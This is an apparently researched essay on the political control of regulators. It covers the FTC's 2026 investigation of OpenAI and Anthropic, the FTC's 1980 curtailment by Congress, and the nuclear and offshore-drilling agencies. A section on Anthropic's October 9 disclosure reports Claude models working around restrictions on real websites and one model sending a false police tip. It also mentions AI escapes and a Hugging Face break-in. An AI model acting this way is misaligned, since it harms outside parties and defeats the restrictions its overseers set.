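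The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court left open whether a President can directly remove officials whom an agency's leaders appoint. If the President can, a White House that disliked an investigation might be able to remove the person running it without removing any commissioners. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, raised another problem. Congress might never have given commissions such broad powers if it had known that the President would control them, but it would probably need a veto-proof majority to take those powers back. McNollgast's theory of political drift describes the same problem.

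The ruling had a limited effect at the FTC because the Democrats had already been gone for 15 months. According to the law firm Weil, the White House already had significant influence over the agency's enforcement, and the old protection may mainly have given the other party's commissioners a voice. Such a voice mattered in the Rytr case, where Ferguson lost the vote in 2024 but put his objections on record, and the agency quoted them at length when it reversed itself a year later. No Democrat was on the commission at the time of the reversal to write the case for keeping the order.

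### Money and staff

Congress gave the FTC $425.7 million for fiscal 2024 and kept it at that level in 2025. The administration asked for about $384 million for 2026, a cut of roughly 10 percent. In May 2025, Chairman Ferguson told House appropriators that the agency's staff had fallen from about 1,300 to about 1,200 and that he was aiming for 1,100, slightly fewer than the 1,123 it had in 2021. The budget figure for fiscal 2027 is about $427 million, but Congress had not settled that year's spending by early December 2026.

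The 2024 sum is more than 40 times what CAISI gets, but it also has to fund antitrust work and enforcement against every kind of consumer fraud. The agency can still send companies questions after cuts on this scale, but it will probably have more trouble evaluating the answers, because a company can reply with a huge number of documents and few consumer lawyers can tell whether a test environment was secure enough. The FTC could ask CAISI for help, but CAISI has little staff to spare and works under the same President.

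### Subpoenas and testimony

On September 30, 2026, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible safety risks in their products. The New York Post had first reported the investigation that day. The timing was awkward for the White House's message because AI executives had visited Trump the day before to sign the voluntary pact under which they would largely police themselves.

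The FTC sent the subpoenas on October 14. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) describes them as civil investigative demands, which an agency uses to gather evidence before it decides whether to sue. Each was more than 50 pages long. The FTC asked OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with their marketing materials and privacy policies. The request for marketing materials and privacy policies suggests a deception case, in which the FTC would compare what the companies told customers with what they knew.

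Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively". If a company refused to answer, the FTC would have to ask a court to enforce its demand, whereas regulators in Brussels might fine the company immediately.

On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. According to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, people at other AI companies received similar demands, but a spokesperson would not name them. Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day. It had already told them that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. An investigation can therefore affect a company long before the FTC proves anything.

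### What Anthropic disclosed on October 9

Five days before the subpoenas, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by its Claude models during evaluations and internal use. The models had acted on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, a small Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, Fortune reported. The police marked the tip as spam but called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

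Anthropic described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Trump's Super Intelligence Force called the use of government systems "fraudulent" and announced that all AI companies must report and fix such incidents immediately. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

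These incidents are an awkward basis for an unfairness case, because a false tip that police discard wastes some time but is hard to call a substantial injury to consumers. They are more useful as evidence about a company's safeguards. If a company needs two months to notice what its model did on a public website, the FTC can reasonably ask what else the company has missed and whether it took that into account in its public statements about safety.

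The Rytr precedent would also give Anthropic and OpenAI only limited protection. Ferguson's argument was about customers who misuse a tool without the seller's knowledge, but in the 2026 incidents the companies were running the models themselves. The Rytr order could still help them because it requires real or likely injury.

### Three explanations

The simplest explanation for the investigation is that AI models had been breaking into other people's systems and the FTC wanted to know why. Its questions and its choice of companies both fit this explanation. The EU's AI Office also began with OpenAI and Anthropic, and European officials have no reason to retaliate against companies on the White House's behalf. Neither regulator is known to have questioned Google about its similar incident.

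Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that the FTC's investigation of the two companies began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates its launch to the summer. If both are right, the investigation began in June or the first three weeks of July, before the public knew of any escape. The FTC has not explained what prompted it. The agency may have learned something privately, or it may have started with an ordinary question about marketing or privacy and added the incidents later.

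Public opinion better explains what happened in the autumn than what happened at the start. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of potential security incidents, Florida's attorney general was asking a court for an injunction against OpenAI, and midterm elections were weeks away. On the day the subpoenas went out, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI over the safety of its chatbot. A federal agency that stayed silent would have looked idle. Curi counts the FTC's probe among several steps the administration took to show firmness. This is not improper in itself, since defenders of presidential control, such as Elena Kagan in 2001, want agencies to respond to voters.

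Ferguson has said, like others in the administration, that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI. But shortly before the investigation became public, he accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into demanding rules that would serve as a "moat" against smaller competitors. His suspicion resembles George Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation for their own benefit. An investigator who suspects this may want to find out whether the companies exaggerate the danger as well as whether they hide it. Marketing materials would help answer both questions.

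The third explanation is political leverage, which could mean two different things. The milder version is that the administration is using the FTC to make companies cooperate on safety. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Force has no statutory authority. A company would break no law merely by ignoring the Force's reporting demand. But five days after that demand, the FTC sent subpoenas about the same subject. This makes the demand harder to ignore, which may be good for safety even though Congress never approved such an arrangement.

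A harsher interpretation of the testimony demand is that the administration is punishing Anthropic, with which it had already fought over military use of its models and access to Mythos and Fable. Curi's claim that the demand "appears to confirm" Anthropic's warning to investors of disproportionate government scrutiny seems too strong. Companies that sell shares have to disclose their risks, so their lawyers tend to list every plausible one. OpenAI had received the same kind of subpoena on the same day, and Anthropic had made the most recent embarrassing disclosure. The timing is suspicious, but a demand sent two weeks earlier or later would also have arrived during preparations for the share sale.

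The incidents best explain what the FTC is asking, and public opinion probably explains some of the timing. The case that the FTC is punishing Anthropic would be stronger if the agency named no other targets, or if it dropped the matter soon after Anthropic gave the administration something unrelated to consumers. Outsiders will find this harder to judge than they would have in 2024, when a commissioner from the other party could have read the file and published a dissent, as Ferguson did in the Rytr case.

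## How Congress cut back the Federal Trade Commission in 1980

The FTC's history is long enough for people to measure how political pressure changes a regulator's enforcement over the years, which is not yet possible for AI regulators. In 1980 Congress let the agency's money run out and then rewrote its powers, and researchers have argued since about who controlled its choice of cases.

### From "too slow" to "national nanny"

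A few years earlier, Congress had wanted an aggressive FTC. In the early 1970s, consumer advocates on a Senate subcommittee held hearings on subjects that the agency then took up. The Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975 confirmed the FTC's power to write rules for whole industries. As late as 1977, Congress was complaining that the agency wrote them too slowly, according to Weingast and Moran's *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982). The FTC also sued the largest oil companies and cereal makers under competition law, and investigated insurers, used-car dealers and undertakers. According to *Achieving Change at the Federal Trade Commission*, it wanted to become "the second most powerful agency in Washington" in consumer protection.

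The FTC's proposal to restrict television advertising to children did the agency the most political damage. In 1978 the FTC agreed to consider banning all ads on programs aimed at children under 8, and ads for the sugary foods most likely to cause tooth decay on programs aimed at children under 12. Parents, teachers, pediatricians and dentists had asked it to act. The chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had spent 14 years on the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee. In *Stoning the National Nanny*, Pertschuk (1981) recalls judging that few members of Congress would side with "junk food" advertisers against children's health.

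A Washington Post editorial called the proposed rule "preposterous" and warned that the FTC would become "a great national nanny". Pertschuk had presented the rule as a way to protect families from advertisers, but the Post described it as the government doing the parents' job. Because the Post was a liberal paper, members of Congress could now oppose the rule with little political risk.

Broadcasters, grocery manufacturers and advertisers fought the proposal, and other industries had their own complaints about the FTC. Funeral directors didn't want to list their prices. The sellers of Encyclopaedia Britannica objected to an order that their salespeople show a card at the door identifying them as salespeople. Senator John Danforth, a Missouri Republican, said he heard complaints about the FTC at "every Kiwanis or Rotary luncheon". Complaints like these were the "fire alarms" that McCubbins,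 Noll and Weingast later described.

In the fall of 1979 the Senate Commerce Committee held seven days of hearings, mostly to hear from companies and trade associations that the FTC was investigating. Pertschuk, defending his own record, conceded that some proposed rules had been too broad but said that no witness had criticized a rule the FTC had put into effect. If he was right, the agency got into trouble over proposals and investigations, before the disputed rules had cost anyone much beyond legal fees.

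### One day without money

The FTC's authorization, the law that capped its appropriations, came up for renewal every three years. Riegel (1981), in *The FTC in the 1980's*, calls this the agency's "Achilles' heel". By the spring of 1980, the FTC had gone almost three years without an authorization. Congress let the agency's temporary funding lapse while members worked on an authorization bill that would limit its powers.

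Until late April 1980, agencies had usually kept working when their money ran out. Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti then advised that this was illegal. The FTC closed a week later, on May 1, although Congress had already moved at the last minute to limit its powers, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Meet the man who paved the way for government shutdowns* (2019). The agency sent 1,600 people home and canceled meetings and court dates. That evening the House voted 284–96, and the Senate 71–10, to give it $7.6 million, about six weeks of its budget.

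The FTC's closure was only partly retaliation. Members of Congress used the lapse in funding as leverage, but the agency had to close because Civiletti had just reinterpreted a law from 1884. Nextgov's *That time one agency shut down for one day and changed government forever* (2025) points out that his opinion has governed every federal budget crisis since.

### What the FTC lost and kept

President Carter signed the *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980* on May 28. In a signing statement, Carter (1980) welcomed its requirements that the FTC base rules on sound economic analysis and look for the least burdensome approach. He was less happy with a clause that let the two houses of Congress together veto a new FTC rule without the President's signature.

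| Target | What Congress did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising to children | Barred a rule based on unfairness in 1980 | The FTC ended the project in 1981 |
| Funeral homes | Limited what a rule could require in 1980 | A rule on price lists took effect in 1984 and still applies |
| Used-car dealers | Vetoed the rule in 1982 | A weaker rule followed after the Supreme Court struck down such vetoes in 1983 |
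| Oil companies and cereal makers | Left the competition cases alone in the 1980 law | The FTC dropped both by early 1982 |

The 1980 law also barred the FTC from investigating insurers unless Congress asked it to, and from investigating farm cooperatives for conduct already exempt from competition law. It limited the FTC's power to write rules on technical standards.

Most of these clauses protected businesses found in nearly every congressional district, such as undertakers, farmers and insurance agents. The largest oil companies got no clause, but the FTC dropped its case against them after Ronald Reagan became president. The oil and cereal cases had both dragged on for years, so politics isn't the only possible reason they ended.

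The FTC's opponents had wanted to cut it back further. According to Pertschuk, for almost every major project that had upset an industry, at least one committee or chamber voted at some point to stop it. But consumer and labor groups, led by older people's organizations, defended the agency, and Carter confronted the congressional negotiators at the White House. *Achieving Change at the Federal Trade Commission* concludes that the FTC survived with its authority "largely intact".

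The law also had an indirect effect that is harder to measure. Pertschuk admits that the FTC backed down in some cases because Congress was threatening to act. Outsiders rarely get such an admission from an agency's head, and without it they might have mistaken these retreats for ordinary changes of priority.

### The slow cut

Although the 1980 law restricted the FTC, it raised the ceiling on the agency's funding. The ceilings below come from *Title 15 Commerce and Trade* of the US Code, and the other figures come from FTC records.

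| Fiscal year | Ceiling in the 1980 law | Appropriation | Staff (full-time equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | – | $65m | 1,746 |
| 1980 | $70m | $66m | 1,719 |
| 1981 | $75m | $71m | 1,667 |
| 1982 | $80m | $69m | 1,491 |
| 1983 | – | $67m | 1,310 |
| 1986 | – | $63m | 1,107 |
| 1989 | – | $66m | 894 |

The agency's staff shrank by 49 percent in ten years while its budget stayed almost the same in dollars. Prices rose by roughly 70 percent over that decade, so the same sum bought about 40 percent less.

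The FTC cuts of the 1980s owe at least as much to Reagan's policy as to the agency's 1979 clash with Congress. Congress gave the FTC $5 million more in the year after the clash, and by 1981 the agency had lost only 79 of the 852 positions it would lose by 1989. The steep fall began in fiscal 1982, when James Miller took over as chairman. Reagan had appointed Miller to slow or reverse the agency's course, and Miller did slow it greatly, according to *The modern FTC* (Hoofnagle, 2016). Some people think the FTC improved. *Achieving Change at the Federal Trade Commission* credits Miller's leadership with laying the foundations for 40 years of acclaim.

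The FTC's staff has never returned to its earlier size. The agency had 1,225 people in 2025, 30 percent fewer than in 1979, and its work now includes investigating AI companies.

### Did Congress control the caseload?

By 1979 many people saw the FTC as a runaway agency that Congress had at last brought under control. *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control* (Weingast and Moran, 1983) tested another explanation, that the FTC had been doing what its overseers in Congress wanted, and then those overseers changed. The small number of hearings before 1979 fits both explanations, because an agency that knows it could lose money or face an investigation may obey without a hearing. The paper therefore examined which laws the FTC chose to enforce.

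Researchers measured the views of senators on the consumer subcommittee using ratings from Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal group that scores legislators from 0 to 100. The ratings alone correctly predicted 82 percent of individual senators' votes on FTC issues. They then compared the subcommittee's average rating with the share of FTC cases under different laws from 1964 to 1976.

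When the subcommittee was more liberal, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth in Lending Act, a new law that made lenders disclose the cost of credit. The subcommittee chairman's liberalism rating had a similar effect. With a more liberal subcommittee, the FTC brought a smaller share of its cases under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law that protects small shops from the discounts big buyers get. The share of cases about fur, wool and textile labels also changed as the theory predicted.

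In their 1982 summary, Weingast and Moran connect these results to the clash of 1979. After the 1976 election, the subcommittee shrank from 14 members to 6, only 2 of whom had served on it before. Its average rating then fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. Weingast and Moran predict that a 31-point fall would cause a "drastic reduction" in the share of Truth in Lending cases, but they give no percentage. Their estimates stop in 1976, so this is a forecast based on the earlier pattern.

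Pertschuk's memoir supports part of Weingast and Moran's account. As a Senate staff member, he had enjoyed making FTC commissioners "bend to the will of Congress", and later, as FTC chairman, he failed to notice how far the committee had moved. More than two years passed between the change in the committee's membership and the hearings. Weingast and Moran attribute this delay to the many cases and rules the FTC had already begun, and perhaps to Pertschuk's ties to the old committee.

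### The critics

Two critics replied in the letters pages of Regulation's *Politics and Economic Inefficiency* in 1982. Paul Chassy, of Catholic University's law school, argued that an ADA rating is a poor guide to a senator's view of the FTC. Wendell Ford, the subcommittee's new chairman, had a low rating but a good record on consumer protection. Chassy also explained the change in cases differently, arguing that Robinson-Patman cases fell because Paul Rand Dixon had left the FTC's chairmanship, and consumer cases because the agency was writing rules instead. If anything, Congress was pressing the agency to go back to individual cases.

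Robert Katzmann, of the Brookings Institution, objected that the study ignored the House of Representatives and how the FTC's own lawyers and economists made decisions. Business lobbying had also become more sophisticated just as the subcommittee changed. Weingast and Moran replied that the staff did start initiatives of their own, but that Congress determined which ones survived.

The political scientist Terry Moe published a fuller critique in 1987, summarized in Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of anonymous student notes. Moe argued that an agency answers to several parties, including the president, different parts of Congress and factions within its own staff. President Nixon appointed two chairmen in a row who fired political appointees and made a sleepy FTC active. Many members of Congress resisted because they valued those jobs as favors to hand out. A study that leaves out Nixon will credit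 Congress with the change.

Moe also doubted that Congress has strong means of controlling agencies. A budget cut can't make an agency enforce a neglected law, since it leaves the agency with fewer people to enforce it. New laws are hard to pass, and presidents choose the commissioners. Congress can sometimes overcome these obstacles, as it did with the 1980 law, but that took a year of hearings and bargaining and a lapse in funding.

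Wikisum's anonymous *Weingast and Moran* says the original statistics had serious problems but doesn't explain them. Weingast and Moran redid the analysis with Randall Calvert in 1986. Even if the original statistics were sound, 13 years is a short period for separating the subcommittee's influence from other changes. The study is good evidence that the change of senators helped cause the 1979 clash, but weaker evidence that senators had chosen the FTC's cases before then.

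### Appointments and signals

Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tracked the output of seven agencies through the late Carter and early Reagan years and looked for changes after politicians acted. All seven agencies responded, and appointments had more influence than budgets, new laws, signals from Congress or reorganizations. The FTC's staff figures are consistent with this ranking, because the big fall came with a new chairman. But Reagan was changing budgets and leaders at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

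The main finding of *Adaptive Signal Processing, Hierarchy, and Budgetary Control in Federal Regulation* (Carpenter 1996) is that presidents and committees used budget changes to influence agencies mostly by signaling their wishes to staff, rather than by leaving too little money for the work. The closure of May 1980 is a possible example. It cost about $700,000, or 1 percent of the year's budget, which was far too little to limit the FTC's casework, but the message was clear to everyone at the agency.

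Carpenter also found that layers of hierarchy slow an agency's response to budget changes, which limits how well politicians can use the budget to steer it. Agencies inside the executive branch, which now include CAISI, responded more strongly after 1970 because presidents had tightened their oversight.

Carpenter's result suggests that budget cuts often deter regulators as threats do, by making further retaliation seem more likely. Officials may therefore react strongly to a small cut if they expect more to follow, and react little to a large one that they know has nothing to do with their decisions.

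Political influence may also be weaker at the end of a case than at the beginning. *The Political Economy of Federal Trade Commission Administrative Decision Making* (Coate and Kleit, 1995) examined merger cases that the commissioners judged in-house. It found little evidence that outside political pressure influenced the decisions, but the commissioners' party mattered, which again suggests that appointments are a source of political influence. One of the researchers worked at the FTC, and the study could not include cases that pressure had kept the agency from opening.

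All these studies have trouble showing cause and effect, because politicians seldom change an agency's funding or leaders at random. A stronger test would use a change unrelated to the agency, such as the death of a committee chairman. The turnover of 1977 came fairly close, since Pertschuk attributes it to deaths, retirements and elections, but Weingast and Moran's estimates end in 1976.

### What carries over to a staff of forty

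Of the lessons from the FTC, the power of appointments probably applies best to AI safety regulators. A new FTC chairman needed other commissioners' votes to change the agency's course, but neither CAISI nor the EU AI Office has an independent board that could resist a new director.

The FTC lost half its staff over a decade but could still bring cases, because it had started with more than 1,700 people. The AI Office's safety unit has about 40, so a budget cut would limit its work as well as send a message. If five people left, the unit might lose its only specialist in biological weapons or in securing a test environment, and with that person the ability to challenge a company's answers on the subject.

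It is harder to predict how fast such a unit would respond to pressure. Forty people can change course faster than a large bureaucracy, but the AI Office is part of the European Commission, and its biggest decisions have to pass through many layers. Those layers slow its response to a dangerous model, but if Carpenter is right about hierarchy, they also give it some protection from sudden political swings.

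It will be many years, if ever, before researchers can study AI regulators the way Weingast and Moran studied the FTC. The FTC brought enough cases for them to compare the shares brought under different laws. If the AI Office opens two investigations in a year and drops one, half its caseload disappears, and no statistical method can show whether politics was the reason. Researchers will have to rely mostly on documents and testimony like Pertschuk's.

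The FTC's opponents had members in every senator's home state. The handful of AI companies lack that local presence, although they can pay for election campaigns. But the businesses that use their models are everywhere. A request for documents won't bother those customers, while an order to withdraw a popular model could quickly turn thousands of them against the regulator. The political risk is therefore much higher for the steps that the AI Office hasn't yet tried.

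The FTC also had supporters whom an AI regulator may lack. Pertschuk could tell senators about a Connecticut widow whose funeral director falsely told her that the law required a casket for cremation and made her buy an expensive one. By Pertschuk's account, the committee had stopped listening, but organized consumers were still listening. The possible victims of a future AI catastrophe have no organization. The president supported the FTC against Congress, whereas much of the pressure on CAISI has come from the White House.

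The AI Office is at least safe from a closure like the FTC's in 1980, because EU institutions that fail to agree on a budget can keep spending about one-twelfth of the previous year's amount each month. CAISI has no such guarantee if Congress lets the current stopgap law expire.

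## Agencies told to promote an industry and police it: nuclear power and offshore drilling

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which first made commercial nuclear power possible, Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to help companies build reactors and to keep those reactors safe. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing too many requirements on the young industry.

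This dual mandate had a practical advantage in 1954. Nearly everyone in the country who understood reactors worked for the AEC or its laboratories, so a separate regulator would have struggled to find staff.

### How the AEC handled bad news

The first serious conflict came in 1956, over a reactor near Detroit called Fermi 1. The AEC's safety advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, wrote that they didn't know enough to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. The AEC issued a construction permit anyway, reasoning that the company could settle the open questions before it applied for an operating license. It also withheld the advisers' report at first.

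Congress responded in 1957 by making the committee permanent by law and requiring the AEC to publish the committee's reports on reactor applications. CAISI has no such guarantee. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant at Fermi 1 and some of the fuel melted, but no dangerous amount of radiation escaped.

The AEC kept another document private for much longer. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory had estimated that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people. When companies began planning much larger reactors, the AEC asked for an update, and by 1965 the worst case was as high as 45,000 deaths. The public didn't see these results until 1973. The estimate assumed that the safeguards would fail and gave no probability of that happening, so officials could reasonably fear that people would mistake it for a forecast. They could have published it with that explanation,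 but an agency promoting reactors had a strong reason not to.

Safety research suffered the most from the dual mandate. If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, emergency pumps have to flood the core before the fuel melts. In 1970 and 1971, Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) researchers in Idaho tested this emergency cooling on a small model of a reactor. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90 percent of the water escaped through the break.

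The AEC's regulatory staff needed more safety experiments but could not order them. The division that developed reactors controlled the research money, and its head, Milton Shaw, gave priority to a new type of reactor, the breeder. The side of the agency that promoted nuclear power could therefore decide which of the regulators' safety questions to study. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973, experts from the AEC's own laboratories questioned its rules on emergency cooling.

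Alvin Weinberg, who ran the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory and had pressed for more safety work, lost his job in 1973. He later recalled that Representative Chet Holifield, a leader of the congressional committee on atomic energy, had suggested that anyone so worried about reactor safety should perhaps leave the field. Safety was probably not the only reason Weinberg lost his job, because he had also quarreled with Shaw about which reactors to develop. Larger tests later in the decade suggested that emergency cooling worked better than the small model had indicated. The AEC may have been right about the equipment, but it had licensed large reactors before it had evidence from these tests.

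### Why Congress split the agency

By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to separate the AEC's two jobs. Critics thought the agency was too close to the industry, while supporters worried that public distrust was delaying new plants. President Nixon, facing an oil embargo, wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing and do it faster. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave reactor development to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department, and licensing and safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

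The act gave the NRC its own research office, which solved the problem with Shaw's division. It also set up a five-member commission, with no more than three members from one party, and gave the members protection against removal.

Splitting up the AEC did not immediately change attitudes, since much of the NRC's staff came from the old agency. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found the NRC so preoccupied with licensing that it had neglected broader safety questions. The commission also found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook remained.

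The NRC could be lenient long after that generation had retired. In 2001 its staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio inspected for cracks by the end of the year, but the agency let the owner wait until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. No law required the NRC to consider the owner's costs, but its inspector general concluded that concern about them had largely driven the delay. The agency's leaders disputed this.

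### The case that the NRC was too cautious

The NRC's critics have a serious argument. Reviewers get blamed for an accident but not for a plant that never gets built, and applicants pay by the hour for their time. NuScale, which designs small reactors, applied for approval of its first design at the end of 2016 and received final certification in January 2023. It spent about $500 million on the application.

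Delay can also kill people if a coal plant runs in a reactor's place. In 2007 Markandya and Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power fewer than 0.1. A one-gigawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so on these figures replacing coal with that reactor would save almost 200 lives a year. The number would be much lower if the reactor replaced a modern American coal plant with good filters, and lower still if it replaced natural gas. A regulator that counts only radiation risks leaves these deaths out of its decisions.

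The NRC was often not the main obstacle, however. It licensed 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018, but companies have finished only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Licensing those two took about four years, while building them took more than eleven and cost over $30 billion. NuScale's first planned project collapsed ten months after the NRC certified its design, because the expected price of its electricity had risen. Slow reviews add to costs, but faster ones would not have saved most of the abandoned projects.

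### The return to promotion

Congress accepted part of the critics' case in the ADVANCE Act, which the Senate passed 88 to 2 and President Biden signed in July 2024. The act required the NRC to add efficiency to its mission statement and to avoid "unnecessarily" limiting nuclear energy or its benefits to society. In January 2025 the commissioners adopted a new statement, under which the agency protects the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.

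This wording is milder than the AEC's old mandate. An official can avoid unnecessary limits by answering letters promptly and dropping pointless paperwork, without approving anything unsafe. The word "enabling" goes a little further, because a regulator that rejects a reactor has not enabled it.

President Trump's executive order of May 23, 2025, came much closer to a dual mandate. It directed the NRC to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, and to decide on new reactors within 18 months. It set a national goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. It also directed the agency to cut its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had objected to Fermi 1, to the minimum the law allows.

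Three weeks later Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman. Hanson said Trump had given no cause. A White House spokesperson said organizations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". Hanson had not been an obvious opponent of new reactors, so his dismissal looks more like a demand for loyalty than a dispute over licensing. The Supreme Court's ruling on the FTC a year later probably left the remaining commissioners with little legal protection against dismissal either.

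In September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes this as the latest step in carrying out an order to refocus the agency on encouraging new nuclear power. Congress had created the NRC half a century earlier to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion.

### Faster reviews and fewer reviewers

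On November 9, 2026, the NRC issued a construction permit for Long Mott, a four-reactor plant at a Dow chemical site in Texas. August (2026), in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump as Democrats Prepare to Take Over*, reports that the agency met its 18-month schedule and that this was the third advanced reactor project it cleared for construction that year. Staff had finished the safety review a month early. Dow has not committed to building the plant.

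The comparison with NuScale's six years is somewhat unfair, because a construction permit leaves some questions for the operating license, as it did at Fermi 1. It is also unclear who deserves the credit. Counting back 18 months leads to May 2025, when the ADVANCE Act was already in force and Trump signed his order. An NRC spokesperson credited a core team of experts and close work with the applicant. Another official has said that artificial intelligence is cutting months off reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*).

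GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditors, found that the NRC had lost about 500 staff on net between July 2024 and June 2026, roughly a sixth of its workforce. Most of the losses were voluntary retirements. The ADVANCE Act had given the NRC new powers to hire directly, set pay more flexibly and award bonuses. By July 2026 it had used only the bonuses, paying 18 people a total of $335,000 for performance. Officials said that before using the other two powers, they needed to finish a planning tool, which they had already delayed several times.

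This is hard to reconcile with a policy of licensing more reactors. A deadline can make an adequately staffed agency more disciplined, but an agency that is losing experts may meet it by asking fewer questions. Outsiders would have trouble telling which had happened, since both agencies would issue the permit on time.

There is no evidence yet that the changes have made reactors less safe, but this is only mildly reassuring because the newly approved plants aren't running and serious accidents are rare. In September, a House committee unanimously approved six bills whose subjects include staffing and independent technical review. Finan (2026) argues in *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* that such reforms will last only if the agency becomes more efficient while preserving safety oversight and public confidence.

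### Offshore drilling and the money it brought in

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had an even more direct stake in its industry than the AEC. The Interior Department created it in 1982 to lease seabed to oil companies, collect the government's royalties and inspect the rigs. The agency collected about $13 billion a year, and its offshore program had a staff of about 900, including engineers, scientists and inspectors, according to a case study by the Institute for Environmental Diplomacy & Security (2021).

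On April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people, and nearly 4 million barrels of oil spilled into the sea. President Obama appointed a commission to investigate. Safety and Health Magazine's *Blame to go around* quotes the commission's conclusion that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had "from birth" a built-in incentive to promote drilling, in tension with its safety duties.

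The Department of the Interior's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report*, an internal review from 2010, found that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf and 5 for 23 facilities in the Pacific. Since the early 1980s, offshore oil production had almost tripled while the agency's staff had shrunk by about a third.

MMS lacked some important rules. In a negative-pressure test, a crew lowers the pressure inside a well before leaving it to see whether oil or gas leaks in. The crew at Macondo misread the results of such a test. MMS did not require one and had no detailed rules for testing the cement that sealed the well, according to the commission's findings, reprinted in *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011). Interior's acting inspector general told Congress that the agency's rules for investigating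 an accident amounted to five short paragraphs, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *DOI's in-house watchdog studying MMS operating gaps*.

In its recommendations, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill says MMS also tried under several administrations to require companies to manage their risks through a documented safety system. The industry objected, and MMS adopted the requirement only in September 2010, five months after the blowout. MMS also proposed that companies report more data on accidents, but dropped the idea when the White House budget office sided with companies that complained about the cost. The United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling among comparable countries but the lowest reported injury rate, which suggests that companies were not reporting many injuries.

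MMS also lacked expertise. Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010) quotes the commission's co-chairman, William Reilly, who said regulators had "failed utterly" to keep up with deepwater technology. The agency struggled to recruit engineers because oil companies paid better. Some inspectors in Louisiana had accepted sports tickets and hunting trips from companies, and one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there.

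### Dividing the agency and putting it back together

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the breakup of MMS a month after the explosion. The Department of the Interior announced the order in *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions*. A new office took over royalty collection in 2010. The next year the department divided the rest of MMS into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which leased tracts, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which inspected rigs.

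The national commission went further, recommending that Congress create a safety agency by law, with a fixed-term director and steady funding from industry fees. Congress did not, and the new safety bureau existed only by a secretary's order.

The safety bureau wrote stricter rules on controlling wells and had more inspectors than MMS, but separation did not fix its other weaknesses. In February 2016, Congress's auditors reported that the bureau's restructuring had made little progress on long-standing problems with investigations and enforcement, and that it still used procedures from before the disaster. In 2019, under a director appointed by Trump's first administration, it relaxed parts of its well-control rule. A year later, current and former employees described a demoralized and divided agency in E&E News' *'Broken' Interior agency struggles 10 years after Gulf spill*. The bureau's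 leaders replied that companies were complying better and that the rules had become more efficient.

On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged the two bureaus into the Marine Minerals Administration. He could do this with a four-page order because his predecessor had also separated them by order. The Interior Department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, makes a fairly good case for the merger. The bureaus had duplicate executives and computer systems, and the safety reforms adopted since 2010 remain in force. Royalty collection also stays in a separate office, so the new agency will not have the direct interest in revenue that MMS had.

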